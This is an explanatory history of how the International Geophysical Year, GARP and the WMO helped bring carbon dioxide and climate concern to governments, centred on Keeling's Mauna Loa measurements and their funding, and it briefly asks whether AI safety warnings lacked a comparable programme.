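# How the International Geophysical Year and the Global Atmospheric Research Programme carried climate concern to governments, and whether AI lacked an equivalent

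## Weather, climate and the international bodies that studied them

The International Geophysical Year (IGY) was a coordinated study of the Earth by scientists from 67 nations, from July 1957 to December 1958. The Global Atmospheric Research Programme (GARP) ran from 1967 to 1982 and dealt with weather prediction and the physical basis of climate. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, sponsored GARP jointly with the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation of academies and scientific unions.

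Climate change ranked low among the IGY's priorities, according to *International Cooperation* (2026), part of the American Institute of Physics' online history of climate science. GARP's main aim was better weather forecasting. Yet some of the people and committees behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which began assessing climate science under governments' supervision in 1988, had emerged from the two programmes. The order of events does not by itself show how much the programmes did to bring climate to governments' attention.

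Weather is the state of the air at a particular place and time, and climate is the average and range of that weather over a long period. The WMO's classical averaging period is thirty years, according to Switzerland's National Centre for Climate Services. Forecasters and climatologists use many of the same instruments, but forecasters need readings from a wide area within hours, while climatologists can wait for readings but need them taken in the same places and in the same way for decades. If a station changes the hour at which it reads its thermometer, the change may hardly matter to a forecaster but may introduce a false trend into the climate record.

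Until the mid-twentieth century, most climatologists studied individual regions. They explained a place's climate by its latitude, mountains and nearby ocean currents, and gave little thought to the rest of the globe. This approach was poorly suited to studying carbon dioxide, because winds spread the gas through the whole atmosphere within a few years.

### Carbon dioxide in the mid-1950s

Sunlight passes through clear air and heats the ground, which gives off the heat as infrared radiation. Nitrogen, oxygen and argon let that radiation through. Carbon dioxide, water vapour and ozone absorb part of it and send some of the energy back down, so the surface stays warmer than it otherwise would. Extra carbon dioxide raises the height from which radiation escapes to space. The air there is colder and radiates less, so the surface and lower air warm until the outgoing heat again balances the incoming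 sunlight. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C.

Most experts had dropped the idea by 1950, for reasons that seemed sound. Water vapour appeared to block the same infrared bands as carbon dioxide already. Around 1900, an assistant of the physicist Knut Ångström had cut the carbon dioxide in a laboratory tube by a third and found scarcely any change in the radiation that got through. Experts also expected the oceans, which hold about fifty times as much carbon as the air, to absorb whatever industry added.

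Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer who took up meteorology in his spare time, disagreed. Callendar (1938), in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, estimated that burning fuel had added 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years and that three quarters of it was still there. From this he calculated a warming of 0.003°C a year, while thermometers at 200 weather stations showed 0.005°C. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011) observe in *The Sky is Rising!* that his carbon dioxide figures come very close to modern measurements of old air preserved in ice. But they add that scientists no longer see human influence in the warming of Callendar's time. That influence rose above natural variation only in the 1970s, so the meteorologists who doubted his proof were right to do so, even though the mechanism was real.

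The physicist Gilbert Plass answered the water vapour objection in a 1956 article, which American Scientist reprinted in *Carbon Dioxide and the Climate* (2010). Newer measurements showed that each gas absorbs radiation in many narrow lines, and that the lines of carbon dioxide and water vapour seldom coincide. Water vapour also thins out quickly with height, while carbon dioxide does not. Using an electronic computer, Plass found that doubled carbon dioxide would raise the surface temperature by 3.6°C, and that overlap with water vapour would reduce this by no more than a fifth. At the existing rate of fuel burning, the warming would be 1.1°C a century if all the gas stayed in the air.

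That calculation left out any change in clouds or water vapour as the air warmed and was too crude to convince most scientists, according to the American Institute of Physics in *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026). Plass also could not show that carbon dioxide was rising. The old measurements were consistent with a 10 per cent rise in fifty years, but their errors were so large that Plass would not rely on them and asked instead for regular readings at several places over some decades.

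It was harder to establish how quickly the oceans absorb carbon dioxide. Estimates of how long a molecule stays in the air before it enters the sea ran from 16 hours to about 1,000 years, according to *Roger Revelle's Discovery* (American Institute of Physics, 2021). Revelle, who led the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, and the chemist Hans Suess used radioactive carbon to estimate the time at about ten years. This appeared to support the old objection, and most of their paper reads as if it did. But Revelle then worked out something others had missed about seawater chemistry: dissolved carbon dioxide sets off a chain of reactions that resists the change in acidity and drives much of the gas back out. Surface water therefore takes up only about a tenth as much of the extra gas as a simple calculation implies. Revelle taped a paragraph saying so onto the draft, but few readers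 grasped it until two meteorologists in Stockholm, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, explained it clearly in 1959.

Revelle expected carbon dioxide to level off after a few centuries at no more than 40 per cent above its existing level, because the calculation assumed constant industrial emissions. The abstract of Revelle and Suess (1957), *Carbon dioxide exchange between atmosphere and ocean*, describes the available data as inadequate and the coming IGY as an opportunity to collect much of the missing data.

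A well-informed meteorologist in 1957 could accept that carbon dioxide traps heat and still doubt that it was accumulating, or that the warming would be large enough to matter. Charles David Keeling's measurements, which began during the IGY, soon showed that it was accumulating. To work out how large the warming would be, scientists had to calculate the behaviour of the whole atmosphere and check the result against observations from around the world, which no country could make alone.

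### Associations of scientists and associations of states

Weather crosses the small countries of Europe too fast for one nation's stations to give much warning of it. The telegraph let these countries exchange readings, and in 1873 the weather services of Europe and the United States founded the International Meteorological Organization to agree on common units, hours and methods. Its members were the directors of weather services, who met as scientists rather than as government representatives, and any service could refuse or ignore its standards. Edwards (2006), in *Meteorology as Infrastructural Globalism*, reports that it had no permanent secretariat until 1926, and that the secretariat's budget never exceeded $20,000 a year.

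Many directors preferred this arrangement because they feared that official status would lead to political interference and the loss of their independence. Others thought that only governments could secure a permanent exchange of data.

The second group's best argument was the fate of the Réseau Mondial, or "worldwide network". The French meteorologist Léon Teisserenc de Bort proposed in 1905 that the world's stations should report by telegraph to a single system. The organization settled for monthly and yearly averages of pressure, temperature and rain or snowfall from two land stations in each ten-degree square of latitude and longitude, an area about twice the size of France. About 500 stations took part, from 80° north to 61° south. In effect this was a first global climate record. The data for 1911 came out in 1917, later volumes were up to thirteen years late, and the series stopped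 with the figures for 1932.

Edwards blames the delays on unsettled standards, reliance on the post for most of the data, and the voluntary character of the work. Voluntary status was one cause among several. A treaty would not have made the post faster, and nearly all international exchange of weather data stopped during the First World War, which began after the 1911 readings were taken and was still going on when they were published in 1917. But voluntary status explains why the organization could do so little about the other causes. It could not require distant observers to use the standard method, or pay for the clerks needed to chase missing returns.

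An aviation convention signed in Paris in 1919 set guidelines for exchanging weather data by radio several times a day and created an intergovernmental commission to implement its weather standards. Governments recognised that commission rather than the meteorologists' own technical committee on flying. By the 1930s the leaders of the International Meteorological Organization wanted similar standing. They had written to governments in 1929, on the eve of the Depression, and received almost no response. They had a draft treaty ready in Berlin in 1939, but then war broke out.

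Thirty-one governments signed the treaty in Washington in October 1947, and in 1951 the WMO replaced the older organization. Its members were now states, along with some territories that had their own weather services. Under the *Convention of the World Meteorological Organization* (1947), as published by the Supreme Court of the Philippines, each member's principal delegate to the governing Congress should be the director of its weather service. Members share the costs in proportions the Congress sets, and they must "do their utmost" to carry out its decisions. A member that cannot meet a technical requirement must tell the Secretary-General why.

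This power was much weaker than the word "treaty" suggests. The Soviet Union and some other countries kept their own observing hours. In 1955 the Congress divided its rules into standard practices, which all members were to follow, and recommended ones, which were optional, but many members departed even from the standard practices for years afterwards. The larger change was in money and permanence. The WMO spent about $300,000 a year in the early 1950s and nearly $4 million in 1968. By 1972 it and the UN's development funds had put about $55 million into weather services in some 100 developing nations, much of it for training, which the International Meteorological Organization could never have attempted.

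Scientists founded ICSU in Brussels in 1931 with two kinds of members, according to the encyclopedia entry *International Council for Science*: national academies or similar bodies, and international unions that each covered a single science. One of those unions, for geodesy and geophysics, brought together meteorologists, oceanographers and volcanologists. The Dartmouth Alumni Magazine of June 1957 stresses that ICSU drew its support through academies and avoided depending on money from UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, because of that agency's political character. The Australian Academy of Science's *International Science Council* reports that ICSU merged with its social science counterpart in 2018 to form the International Science Council.

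ICSU was good at starting programmes. ICSU (2017) says it develops a programme until it can run independently, often paying some or all of the start-up costs and leaving national and international funders to pay for the research itself. It could put a chemist, an oceanographer and a specialist in polar ice on the same committee, though no weather service employed all of them, and it could choose a subject because scientists found it interesting. But it ran no stations and could not oblige anyone else to run them, so the scale of a programme depended on what scientists in each country could persuade their own governments to pay for.

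The WMO had nearly the opposite strengths. A director who voted for a new observing practice in Geneva could go home and introduce it, with salaried staff and a budget that did not lapse when a project ended. But the same directors were responsible for daily forecasts, and a slow change in the composition of the air was not urgent for any of them. Because members had to be sovereign states, the WMO also faced disputes unrelated to weather. The rule kept out divided Germany and the People's Republic of China, and at the Congress of 1971 the Cuban and American delegates quarrelled openly over Vietnam. ICSU's rules forbade discrimination by citizenship or political belief, but the Cold War still affected its members' budgets.

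### What it means to carry a concern

Carrying a concern means bringing word of a risk from researchers to officials through identifiable people, documents or committees. The IGY came before the IPCC, but that alone does not show that it carried climate concern to governments.

People, documents and successive committees can show how climate concern passed from one body to another. Bolin, who helped to explain the ocean chemistry in 1959, chaired GARP's organising committee from 1968 to 1971. In 1985 scientists meeting at Villach in Austria issued a statement on greenhouse gases, and two years later the World Commission on Environment and Development drew heavily on their findings when it told governments that global warming was a major threat. *A History of Climate Activities* (Zillman, 2009) traces the World Climate Conference of 1979 to the work of a WMO expert panel that had reported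 in 1977.

Advice also needs an official to receive it, which is easy to take for granted. The WMO Congress considered the Villach findings in May 1987, and its delegates spoke for states. But most of them were heads of weather services, who were closer to the science than to the ministers who decide on energy or taxes. A warning that reached them had reached government, but not necessarily anyone who could act on it.

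Sometimes governments raised the concern first. In 1974 the UN General Assembly asked the WMO to study climate change, after drought in the Sahel and a run of very cold northern winters had set off talk of a new ice age. The WMO's panel turned governments' concern towards warming by largely dismissing the talk of cooling and reaffirming that scientists expected temperatures to rise.

Researchers have also warned for decades that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might become dangerous, and for most of that time governments largely ignored them. Was this because AI research had no programme like the IGY or GARP to bring the warnings to governments, or would governments have ignored them anyway?

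Most of the dates below follow Zillman's chronology.

| Date | Event | Who took the step |
|---|---|---|
| July 1957 to December 1958 | International Geophysical Year | ICSU, with scientists of 67 nations |
| 1961 | Resolution calling for joint work on weather and climate | UN General Assembly, addressing the WMO and ICSU |
| 1967 | Start of GARP | WMO and ICSU |
| 1974 | Request for a study of climate change | UN General Assembly, addressing the WMO |
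| 1977 | Final report on climate change | WMO expert panel |
| February 1979 | First World Climate Conference, Geneva | WMO, with other UN agencies and ICSU |
| April to May 1979 | Founding of the World Climate Programme | WMO Congress |
| October 1985 | Villach conference on greenhouse gases | UN Environment Programme, WMO and ICSU |
| May 1987 | Decision that governments should guide future assessments of climate science | WMO Congress |
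| June 1988 | Toronto conference, with a call for action on atmospheric pollution | More than 300 scientists and policy-makers |
| November 1988 | First session of the IPCC | WMO and UN Environment Programme |

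## The International Geophysical Year and the carbon dioxide record

In a fixed-term programme, many countries make the same observations between two agreed dates. Governments accept this more readily than a permanent organisation because they pay once and sign no treaty. The shared dates also let scientists compare what instruments in distant places recorded during the same storm. But the observations usually stop when the funding ends, and a quantity that changes slowly, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, may hardly have changed by then.

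Geophysicists had used this arrangement twice before. Karl Weyprecht, an Austro-Hungarian naval officer, proposed an International Polar Year in 1875. The first took place in the early 1880s and the second in 1932–33. Both times a small number of scientists, mostly European, went to the Arctic and Antarctic, and their results improved magnetic navigation and long-distance radio.

The IGY began as a plan for a third Polar Year. Lloyd Berkner, an American geophysicist and government adviser, suggested it to American and British colleagues at a dinner party in April 1950 (Goossen, 2020, *A benchmark for the environment*). That September Berkner and the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman took the idea to a commission of ICSU. In 1951 ICSU's executive board set up a special committee, with Chapman as its president. Its members came from the unions for astronomy, radio science, geodesy and geophysics,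 geography, and physics, and from the WMO.

The committee chose the period from mid-1957 to the end of 1958 because the Sun's activity, which rises and falls over about eleven years, would then peak. That suited the original aims of studying magnetic storms, the aurora and the structure of the atmosphere. The word "Polar" disappeared from the title because the work needed simultaneous observations at all latitudes.

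### Why governments paid

A few days after the dinner party, Berkner gave the US State Department a report on science and foreign relations. In it he argued that the United States, which led the world in applying discoveries, had the most to gain from a free exchange of them. In a confidential appendix, he recommended watching American scientists who worked with foreign colleagues to learn about technology abroad, especially in the Soviet Union. The armed forces were also interested, because submarines and long-range missiles required precise knowledge of the oceans, the upper air and the shape of the Earth, which no country could collect on its own.

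When the special committee invited countries in November 1952 to form national committees, only a minority agreed at first. Argentina, which had the largest geophysical establishment in South America, did not want foreigners involved in its affairs, and Australia's leading radio physicist admitted to little enthusiasm for the project. The Soviet Union stayed away from nearly all international science until Stalin died in 1953. By March 1954 the president of the Soviet Academy was writing to Chapman, and Soviet leaders then encouraged their allies to take part. China prepared to join but withdrew in protest when Taiwan was admitted at the last minute.

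With both superpowers taking part, scientists in smaller countries could tell their governments that staying out would be embarrassing. Uruguay's committee pointed to the large sums that Brazil and Argentina were spending. The Swiss president and chancellor told their parliament in 1956 that Switzerland could not be indifferent to such a large effort. By Goossen's count, 66 of the world's 97 states took part, though the usual figure is 67.

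The US National Science Foundation had a total budget of $8 million in 1954, and within four years it had received $43 million for the IGY alone. According to the American Institute of Physics, the IGY's organisers hoped to persuade governments to spend about an extra billion dollars on research worldwide.

Very little of this was for climate. Chapman's handwritten list of subjects from a 1952 meeting included meteorology, oceanography, cosmic rays and geology. Planners added satellites in 1954, began to discuss radioactive fallout in 1955, and approved carbon dioxide measurements only in 1956, as a small part of the existing programmes on the oceans and the weather. The IGY's official reports hardly mention computer models of the atmosphere.

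Yet Revelle and Suess had climate in mind when they asked for money to study carbon dioxide at meetings of the American IGY committee's experts in early 1956. The American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024) reports that the ultimate goal recorded in the minutes was to better understand how industrial carbon dioxide would probably affect the climate over the next fifty years. The immediate aim was to learn how seawater takes up the gas. The committee granted Revelle a small sum.

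Revelle also told a congressional subcommittee that burning fossil fuel was "perhaps the greatest geophysical experiment in history". Time magazine wondered whether salt water would flow in the streets of New York and London. The IGY had thus brought greenhouse warming to the attention of American legislators by the late 1950s, but Revelle presented it more as a fascinating experiment than as a warning. Goossen finds the same optimism throughout the IGY's treatment of human effects on the planet. Revelle even urged colleagues to say "artificial radiation" instead of "fall-out".

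### Eighteen months of weather

Meteorology was one of the IGY's largest parts, and scientists from about 100 nations contributed to it. Edwards puts the network at some 2,100 surface stations and 650 stations that sent instruments into the upper air, mostly on balloons. The networks that studied the Earth's magnetism and the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer that reflects radio waves, had only about 250 stations each.

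The planners wanted to see how the atmosphere circulates as a whole, so they arranged three chains of stations from pole to pole. One ran through Europe and Africa along 10°E, another through the Americas between 70° and 80°W, and the third through Japan and Australia. Edwards gives the third chain's meridian as 140°W, which appears to be a slip for 140°E, since 140°W crosses the Pacific far from both countries. The stations collected data at the same time on agreed "regular world days" and during longer "world meteorological intervals". Commercial ships reported from the southern oceans, and meteorologists had extensive readings from Antarctica for the first time.

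Weather observations still had enormous gaps. Even at the height of the IGY, only one station reported high-altitude winds for a stretch of the South Pacific spanning 50 degrees of longitude, a seventh of the way around the Earth. The satellites launched during the IGY returned little useful weather data.

The organisers planned to keep a complete set of the weather data at each of three world data centres, one in the United States, one in the Soviet Union and one at the WMO's headquarters in Geneva. Each host would pay for its own centre. Two full copies would survive if war or politics closed one centre, and neither superpower could keep the data from the other. The centres collected and distributed the data without analysing them, and depended on each national weather service to send its share.

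Weather services had not yet agreed on a standard format for computer data, so the WMO published the data on microcards, which carry tiny photographs of printed pages. A full set of 16,500 cards cost about $6,000. On punched cards, which computers of the time could read, the same data would have filled about 10 million cards weighing some thirty tons. The microcards let poorer weather services own the whole collection, but anyone who wanted to process the figures by computer had to copy them out first. The set was not complete until 1961, more than two years after the observations ended. Edwards compares this with the delays of the Réseau Mondial half a century earlier.

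By then the WMO had already decided not to keep running its data centre. At its 1959 Congress, some delegates wanted the secretariat in Geneva to run the centre permanently, but most preferred to leave publication to the national weather services. They feared that a central collection would duplicate work those services already did and take money from them. The worry was reasonable, since most delegates directed those services, and the IGY set was still unfinished, which weakened the case for a central collection. Instead the WMO compiled catalogues of the data each country held. The IGY catalogue appeared in 1962, followed by two volumes on other data in 1965 and one on machine-readable data in 1972.

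This was a setback for the study of climate. Eighteen months of weather, however well observed, cannot show a change in the thirty-year averages that climatologists use. Berkner had promoted the IGY as a "benchmark" against which later scientists could compare their own measurements, but it would be useful only if somebody measured again in the same way. A permanent global system for weather data came only with the World Weather Watch in the 1960s, but one carbon dioxide project continued after 1958.

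### The Scandinavian network

Few scientists in the early 1950s believed that the atmosphere had a single concentration of carbon dioxide. Published readings ran from under 200 parts per million (ppm) near the North Pole to more than 350 ppm near the equator and over the continents. Kurt Buch, a Finnish chemist who had studied the gas for many years, concluded that each kind of air mass had its own level: 150 to 230 ppm in high Arctic air, 310 to 345 in the north and middle Atlantic, and 320 to 370 in the tropics.

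In May 1954 the Meteorological Institute in Stockholm, directed by the leading meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby, held a conference on atmospheric chemistry. The participants were mainly interested in how the air carries substances that crops need, but they gave carbon dioxide priority, partly because it might alter the climate. They planned a worldwide network of stations, and Nordic universities and institutes were soon running 15 of them under Buch's general direction.

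The observers drew air through a solution of barium hydroxide, which absorbs carbon dioxide, and worked out the amount chemically. They chose open ground away from obvious sources, but the readings still varied widely from place to place and day to day. A nearby forest, factory or flock of sheep could change them, and the method itself was not accurate enough. Rossby wrote that it seemed "almost hopeless" to find the total carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, or its long-term change, from such measurements.

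The scatter did not alarm the observers, because Buch's theory predicted it. Had they expected uniform air, they would have checked their apparatus after readings as low as 200 ppm. Since they expected each air mass to differ, they attributed the errors to the weather. Keeling writes in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2* that nineteenth-century chemists had made much the same mistake, trusting their methods and blaming the atmosphere for the disagreement in their results.

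In 1958 Callendar used several years of the Scandinavian readings to support the view that carbon dioxide was rising about as fast as it would if all the gas from fuel stayed in the air. He was right that it was rising but wrong about how fast, and the readings were too scattered to settle either question.

### Keeling's method

According to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *The Early Keeling Curve*, Charles David Keeling went to the California Institute of Technology in 1953 to work on extracting uranium from granite, but turned to studying carbon in water, limestone and air. He needed an accurate way to measure carbon dioxide, so he built an instrument from a description in a 1916 paper. Liquid nitrogen froze the carbon dioxide out of an air sample, and a column of mercury then showed the pressure of the captured gas in a known volume. This manometric method was very accurate but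 took more than an hour per sample.

Keeling's senior colleagues found money wherever they could. One applied to a foundation that car and oil companies had created to study Los Angeles smog. Another used a contract with the US Atomic Energy Commission, which was interested in isotopes in the air because of its bomb tests.

Keeling camped in forests, on beaches and in the mountains and took air samples day and night. Near plants, the air held more carbon dioxide at night, when plants and soil give it off and the air is still. But on sunny afternoons, when rising air mixes the lower atmosphere, he measured nearly the same concentration at every site, about 315 ppm by his account. At 3,500 metres in California's White Mountains, the concentration barely changed in five days. Keeling concluded that the atmosphere had a background level after all and that earlier observers had missed it.

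Harry Wexler, director of research at the US Weather Bureau, heard about this and invited Keeling to Washington early in 1956. Wexler was already planning an observatory near the summit of Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii surrounded by thousands of kilometres of ocean. Keeling proposed putting an infrared gas analyser there to measure carbon dioxide continuously, which as far as he knew nobody had suggested before. They also discussed putting a second in Antarctica. The interview lasted fifteen minutes, and by the end Wexler had decided to seek IGY money for the scheme.

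Carbon dioxide is a greenhouse gas because it absorbs infrared light, and an infrared analyser uses the same property to measure it. The analyser passes infrared light through an air sample, and the more carbon dioxide the sample contains, the more light it absorbs. Factories used such instruments to monitor industrial processes, which did not require great accuracy. The manufacturer did not claim that its analyser could do what Keeling wanted and would not lend one for a test.

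Keeling's solution was to use the analyser only for comparison, which it did well. It compared the air with mixtures of carbon dioxide and nitrogen, which Keeling had to prepare because no suitable reference gases existed. He measured the exact content of these mixtures with the slow manometric method. A fast instrument on a remote mountain could then give readings nearly as good as those from the laboratory, and stations thousands of kilometres apart could share one scale.

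Most of the IGY planners who heard of this considered it a waste of money, since the old chemical methods were good enough if carbon dioxide really varied by tens of parts per million. Rossby met Keeling once, at a planning meeting in 1956, and seemed upset by the American plan to buy expensive equipment. The evidence for needing it was little more than the few days of steady readings in the White Mountains.

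Revelle had meanwhile hired Keeling to run a carbon dioxide laboratory at Scripps. Revelle accepted the analysers but wanted them to measure air that ships and aircraft had collected in glass flasks over a wide area. This would give a reliable baseline that scientists could check ten or twenty years later, which was how Berkner had described the purpose of the IGY. Wexler preferred continuous readings from one good site. Revelle wanted the aircraft and ship sampling to come first and would not sign the travel orders that Keeling needed to go to Mauna Loa.

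### First readings and the 1960 paper

Keeling used IGY funds from the Weather Bureau to buy four analysers. The first went to Little America, a base on the Antarctic coast, so hastily that it yielded nothing useful until 1958. With the equipment for Mauna Loa ready and the IGY running out, Wexler finally sent a meteorologist, Ben Harlin, to install it without Keeling. Its first reading, in March 1958, was 313 ppm, within 1 ppm of what Keeling had told Harlin to expect.

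The concentration rose by more than 1 ppm in April and again in May. Power failures then stopped the analyser for several weeks. When it restarted in July, the level was below that of March, and it fell further in August. Keeling feared that the readings would prove as erratic as the Scandinavian ones. But from November they climbed steadily, and in 1959 they repeated almost exactly the pattern of the year before. The pattern was seasonal, because plants in the northern hemisphere take carbon dioxide from the air as they grow in summer, and much of it returns in winter when they decay.

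Isotopes provided part of the evidence that plants caused the seasonal swing. Land plants contain slightly less of the heavier form of carbon, carbon-13, than the air does. In samples from the American Pacific coast, the carbon that came and went with the seasons had the same isotopic composition as the carbon in plants. The swing was also larger towards the north and did not appear in the southern hemisphere, which has less vegetation outside the tropics.

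In *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere*, Keeling (1960) published these results and cautiously reported an increase. Wherever the data covered more than a year, the average was higher in the second year than in the first. The rise was about 1.3 ppm a year at the South Pole, where Weather Bureau staff had filled flasks since 1957, and between 0.5 and 1.2 ppm a year over the northern Pacific.

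The measurements succeeded partly because of which readings Keeling rejected. In about half of the Mauna Loa records, he found traces of gas from volcanic vents, of burning on the island, or of air that had lost carbon dioxide on its way up the slope. The published averages therefore used only periods when the wind blew downhill or strongly from the side and the carbon dioxide level stayed nearly constant for several hours. The same seasonal pattern appeared in flasks of air collected from aircraft and on Arctic ice floes, and nothing in the selection would make the second year higher than the first, even if choosing steady readings made the air look steadier than it was.

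### Working out the growth rate

At Mauna Loa the monthly average fell by about 5 ppm between May and October 1959. A yearly increase of less than 1 ppm is easily lost in a swing of that size, so the simplest way to find the increase is to compare the same month in different years. Keeling's table gives 313.4 ppm for March 1958 and 314.4 ppm for March 1960, a rise of 0.5 ppm a year. With only two readings, however, one unusual month would change the result considerably.

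A better estimate uses all the months. About twenty years later Keeling went back to the samples taken near the west coast of the United States from 1955 to 1962 and separated them into a repeating seasonal pattern and a straight line. The line was

concentration = 312.592 + 0.7167 × t,

where the concentration is in ppm and t is the number of years since 1 January 1955. It gives 312.6 ppm at the start and 317.6 ppm seven years later, a rise of 0.72 ppm a year. An alternative method, which fitted smooth yearly and half-yearly waves to the data, gave 0.70. The difference is too small to matter.

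This rate also shows how much of the carbon from fuel stayed in the air. In 1960 Keeling calculated that carbon dioxide would rise by 1.4 ppm a year if all of it did. Dividing 0.72 by 1.4 gives 0.51, so about half remained and the rest went elsewhere, mostly into the sea. The South Pole figure of 1.3 ppm would have given 93 per cent, implying that the oceans absorbed almost nothing. Keeling warned in 1960 that a small shift in the seasonal exchange with plants could have distorted such a short record. By early 1962, four years of measurements at Mauna Loa had made it clear that about half remained. The first paper was right that carbon dioxide was rising, but its record was too short to establish how fast.

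The lowest and highest carbon dioxide levels in the older literature differed by at least 150 ppm, equal to about two centuries of growth at 0.72 ppm a year. Keeling (1976) later reported that the yearly average at Mauna Loa rose by 3.4 per cent between 1959 and 1971, more slowly in the mid-1960s and faster afterwards. That is roughly 0.9 ppm a year.

### Paying for a record without an end date

Nobody had planned for the measurements to continue. By November 1958 the IGY money was nearly gone, and the carbon dioxide work would have stopped. Suess then asked Revelle to give Keeling about $10,000 of IGY funds set aside for Suess's own research on radioactive carbon, and asked the Atomic Energy Commission to replace the money. Agencies then let senior scientists move funds this way. The National Science Foundation later took over much of the cost. Its budget was growing, partly because the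 launch of the satellite Sputnik had alarmed Americans about Soviet science.

At its height, the IGY's carbon dioxide sampling covered most oceans and every continent except Africa. Dozens of places sent flasks to Scripps, and Japan ran a large programme of its own. The work later shrank outside Mauna Loa, where the analyser became its lasting core.

Carbon dioxide monitoring at Mauna Loa nearly ended after Congress cut the federal budget in the early 1960s and the Weather Bureau had to stop paying for research that did not bear directly on forecasting. The continuous analyser at the South Pole shut down at the end of 1963, and staff at Mauna Loa heard at one point that the whole observatory would probably close. The carbon dioxide programme needed roughly $100,000 a year. In the spring of 1964 the Mauna Loa analyser broke down, leaving a gap in the record. Keeling used the breakdown to argue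 for a full-time technician and, with help from allies, obtained enough money from the National Science Foundation to restart.

In 1965 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended measuring carbon dioxide "for at least the next several decades". The IGY's data had thus helped bring the subject to the White House's advisers within five years of the 1960 paper. But the recommendation secured only the bare minimum of funding for a few years, and severe cuts threatened the programme again by 1970.

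Keeling's measurements were hard to fund partly because they fitted neither basic research nor weather forecasting. The National Science Foundation existed to support new discoveries, and its officials disliked paying to extend an existing record. They told Keeling they would not fund "routine monitoring" indefinitely. According to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons*, the programme at one stage had to produce two discoveries a year from its records. Weather agencies objected that a slow rise in carbon dioxide did not help them forecast the next day's weather. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which absorbed the Weather Bureau, took over the observatory in 1973 under a budget for "inadvertent climate modification" and began its own carbon dioxide measurements there in May 1974.

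NOAA's arrival created a new threat to funding, because officials now saw little reason to pay for two sets of readings. In 1981 the National Science Foundation was about to end its support, and the Department of Energy, which had stepped in, also planned to stop once Ronald Reagan's appointees took charge. Congressional hearings and press attention persuaded the administration to back down in the dispute, which was over barely $200,000 a year.

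### Would the signal have come without the IGY?

Spencer Weart argues in his history for the American Institute of Physics that without IGY money this warning might have come "a decade or more" later. Keeling, slightly more cautious, thought that if the stations at Mauna Loa and the South Pole had not proved their worth before the cuts of 1963 and 1964, nobody would have started work at such remote sites for at least several more years.

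Some of this work would have happened without the IGY. By 1956 Keeling had found the background level of carbon dioxide and had an accurate method, with no help from the IGY. Wexler's plans for a larger building on Mauna Loa dated from 1955, and the Weather Bureau and the National Bureau of Standards shared the observatory's costs. In Sweden, Walter Bischof took charge of the national measurements in 1959, came to doubt them after comparing ground readings with samples from aircraft, and began using an infrared analyser. Keeling estimated that Bischof's group would have had much better data within a year or two.

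The IGY supplied money for four analysers that most experts thought unnecessary, along with the laboratory at Scripps and access to ships, aircraft and Antarctic bases. In an ordinary year Wexler would have had to defend buying the analysers against the Weather Bureau's other needs. With so much new money available, the organisers could afford to risk some of it on a young chemist's hunch. Abundant Cold War funding for geophysics probably mattered as much as the IGY's name, as the rescue by Suess suggests, but in 1956 much of that money came through the IGY.

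If the Swedish group had begun accurate readings in about 1961, a firm answer would probably have come in the second half of the 1960s, about five years late. It took four years of readings at Mauna Loa to show how much of the fuel carbon stayed in the air, and a Scandinavian site, with farmland and forest upwind, would probably have needed longer. Revelle's alternative was to measure once, and again after ten or twenty years. At 0.72 ppm a year, the level would have risen by about 7 ppm in a decade, little more than the seasonal swing, and scientists who did not know about that swing might have compared a May reading with an October one. According to Scripps, critics could also fairly have asked whether measurements taken a decade or two apart were comparable.

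A delay of about five years seems likely, and a decade is plausible. A longer delay would mean that no agency bought the analysers at any time in the 1960s, which is hard to believe once Bischof had one. The length matters because, by Scripps's account, the curve began to receive serious attention in the early 1970s and then played a key part in starting research on how carbon dioxide affects climate. A five-year delay would still have left a short but convincing record by then, whereas after a delay of ten years or more, scientists advising governments in the 1970s would have had to argue from disputed data.

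### The record today

NOAA's *Trends in CO2* gives an average of 429.12 ppm at Mauna Loa for July 2026, against 427.87 ppm a year earlier. The level is more than a third higher than when Harlin switched on the analyser. The global average rose by 2.5 ppm a year between 2016 and 2025, according to NOAA figures reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *Another record high for NOAA Annual Greenhouse Gas Index in 2025* (2026). That is about three and a half times the rate in Keeling's early data. Caltech's *Atmospheric carbon dioxide is rising at almost twice the past decade's average* (2026) reports from satellite measurements that the gas was rising at nearly twice that ten-year average in late 2026, during a strong El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific).

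Scripps still makes its own measurements alongside NOAA's. Keeling's son Ralph, who now directs them, told Scientific American (*Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*) that the programme received about $700,000 a year until the National Science Foundation withdrew, and about half that afterwards. In 2013 a public appeal raised enough to pay salaries until other support arrived. Cuts at NOAA under President Trump put the record at risk again in 2025. Revkin's *A Vital Challenge* describes how Ralph Keeling has since brought together scientists from other fields whose long-term measurements depend on equally unreliable federal support. In August 2026 NOAA was still publishing new monthly averages from Mauna Loa.

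## The World Weather Watch, a permanent observing system

Keeling's carbon dioxide record was often in danger because no agency was obliged to pay for it. Governments accepted something close to such an obligation for weather observations in the 1960s. The World Weather Watch is a permanent system for observing the weather everywhere, exchanging the readings within hours and turning them into forecasts. The WMO's Congress approved the idea in 1963 and a working plan in 1967, and the Watch became the organisation's main activity. It owed much of its political backing to President Kennedy's search for something on which the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate.

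### From Rossi's request to Resolution 1721

Early in 1961 the physicist Bruno Rossi telephoned Jule Charney, his colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Charney had led the group that produced the first successful computer weather forecasts in 1950, and Rossi advised Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser. As Charney remembered the call, Kennedy wanted international cooperation that used space technology for non-military purposes. The United States had launched its first weather satellite, TIROS I, in April 1960, so meteorology was an obvious candidate.

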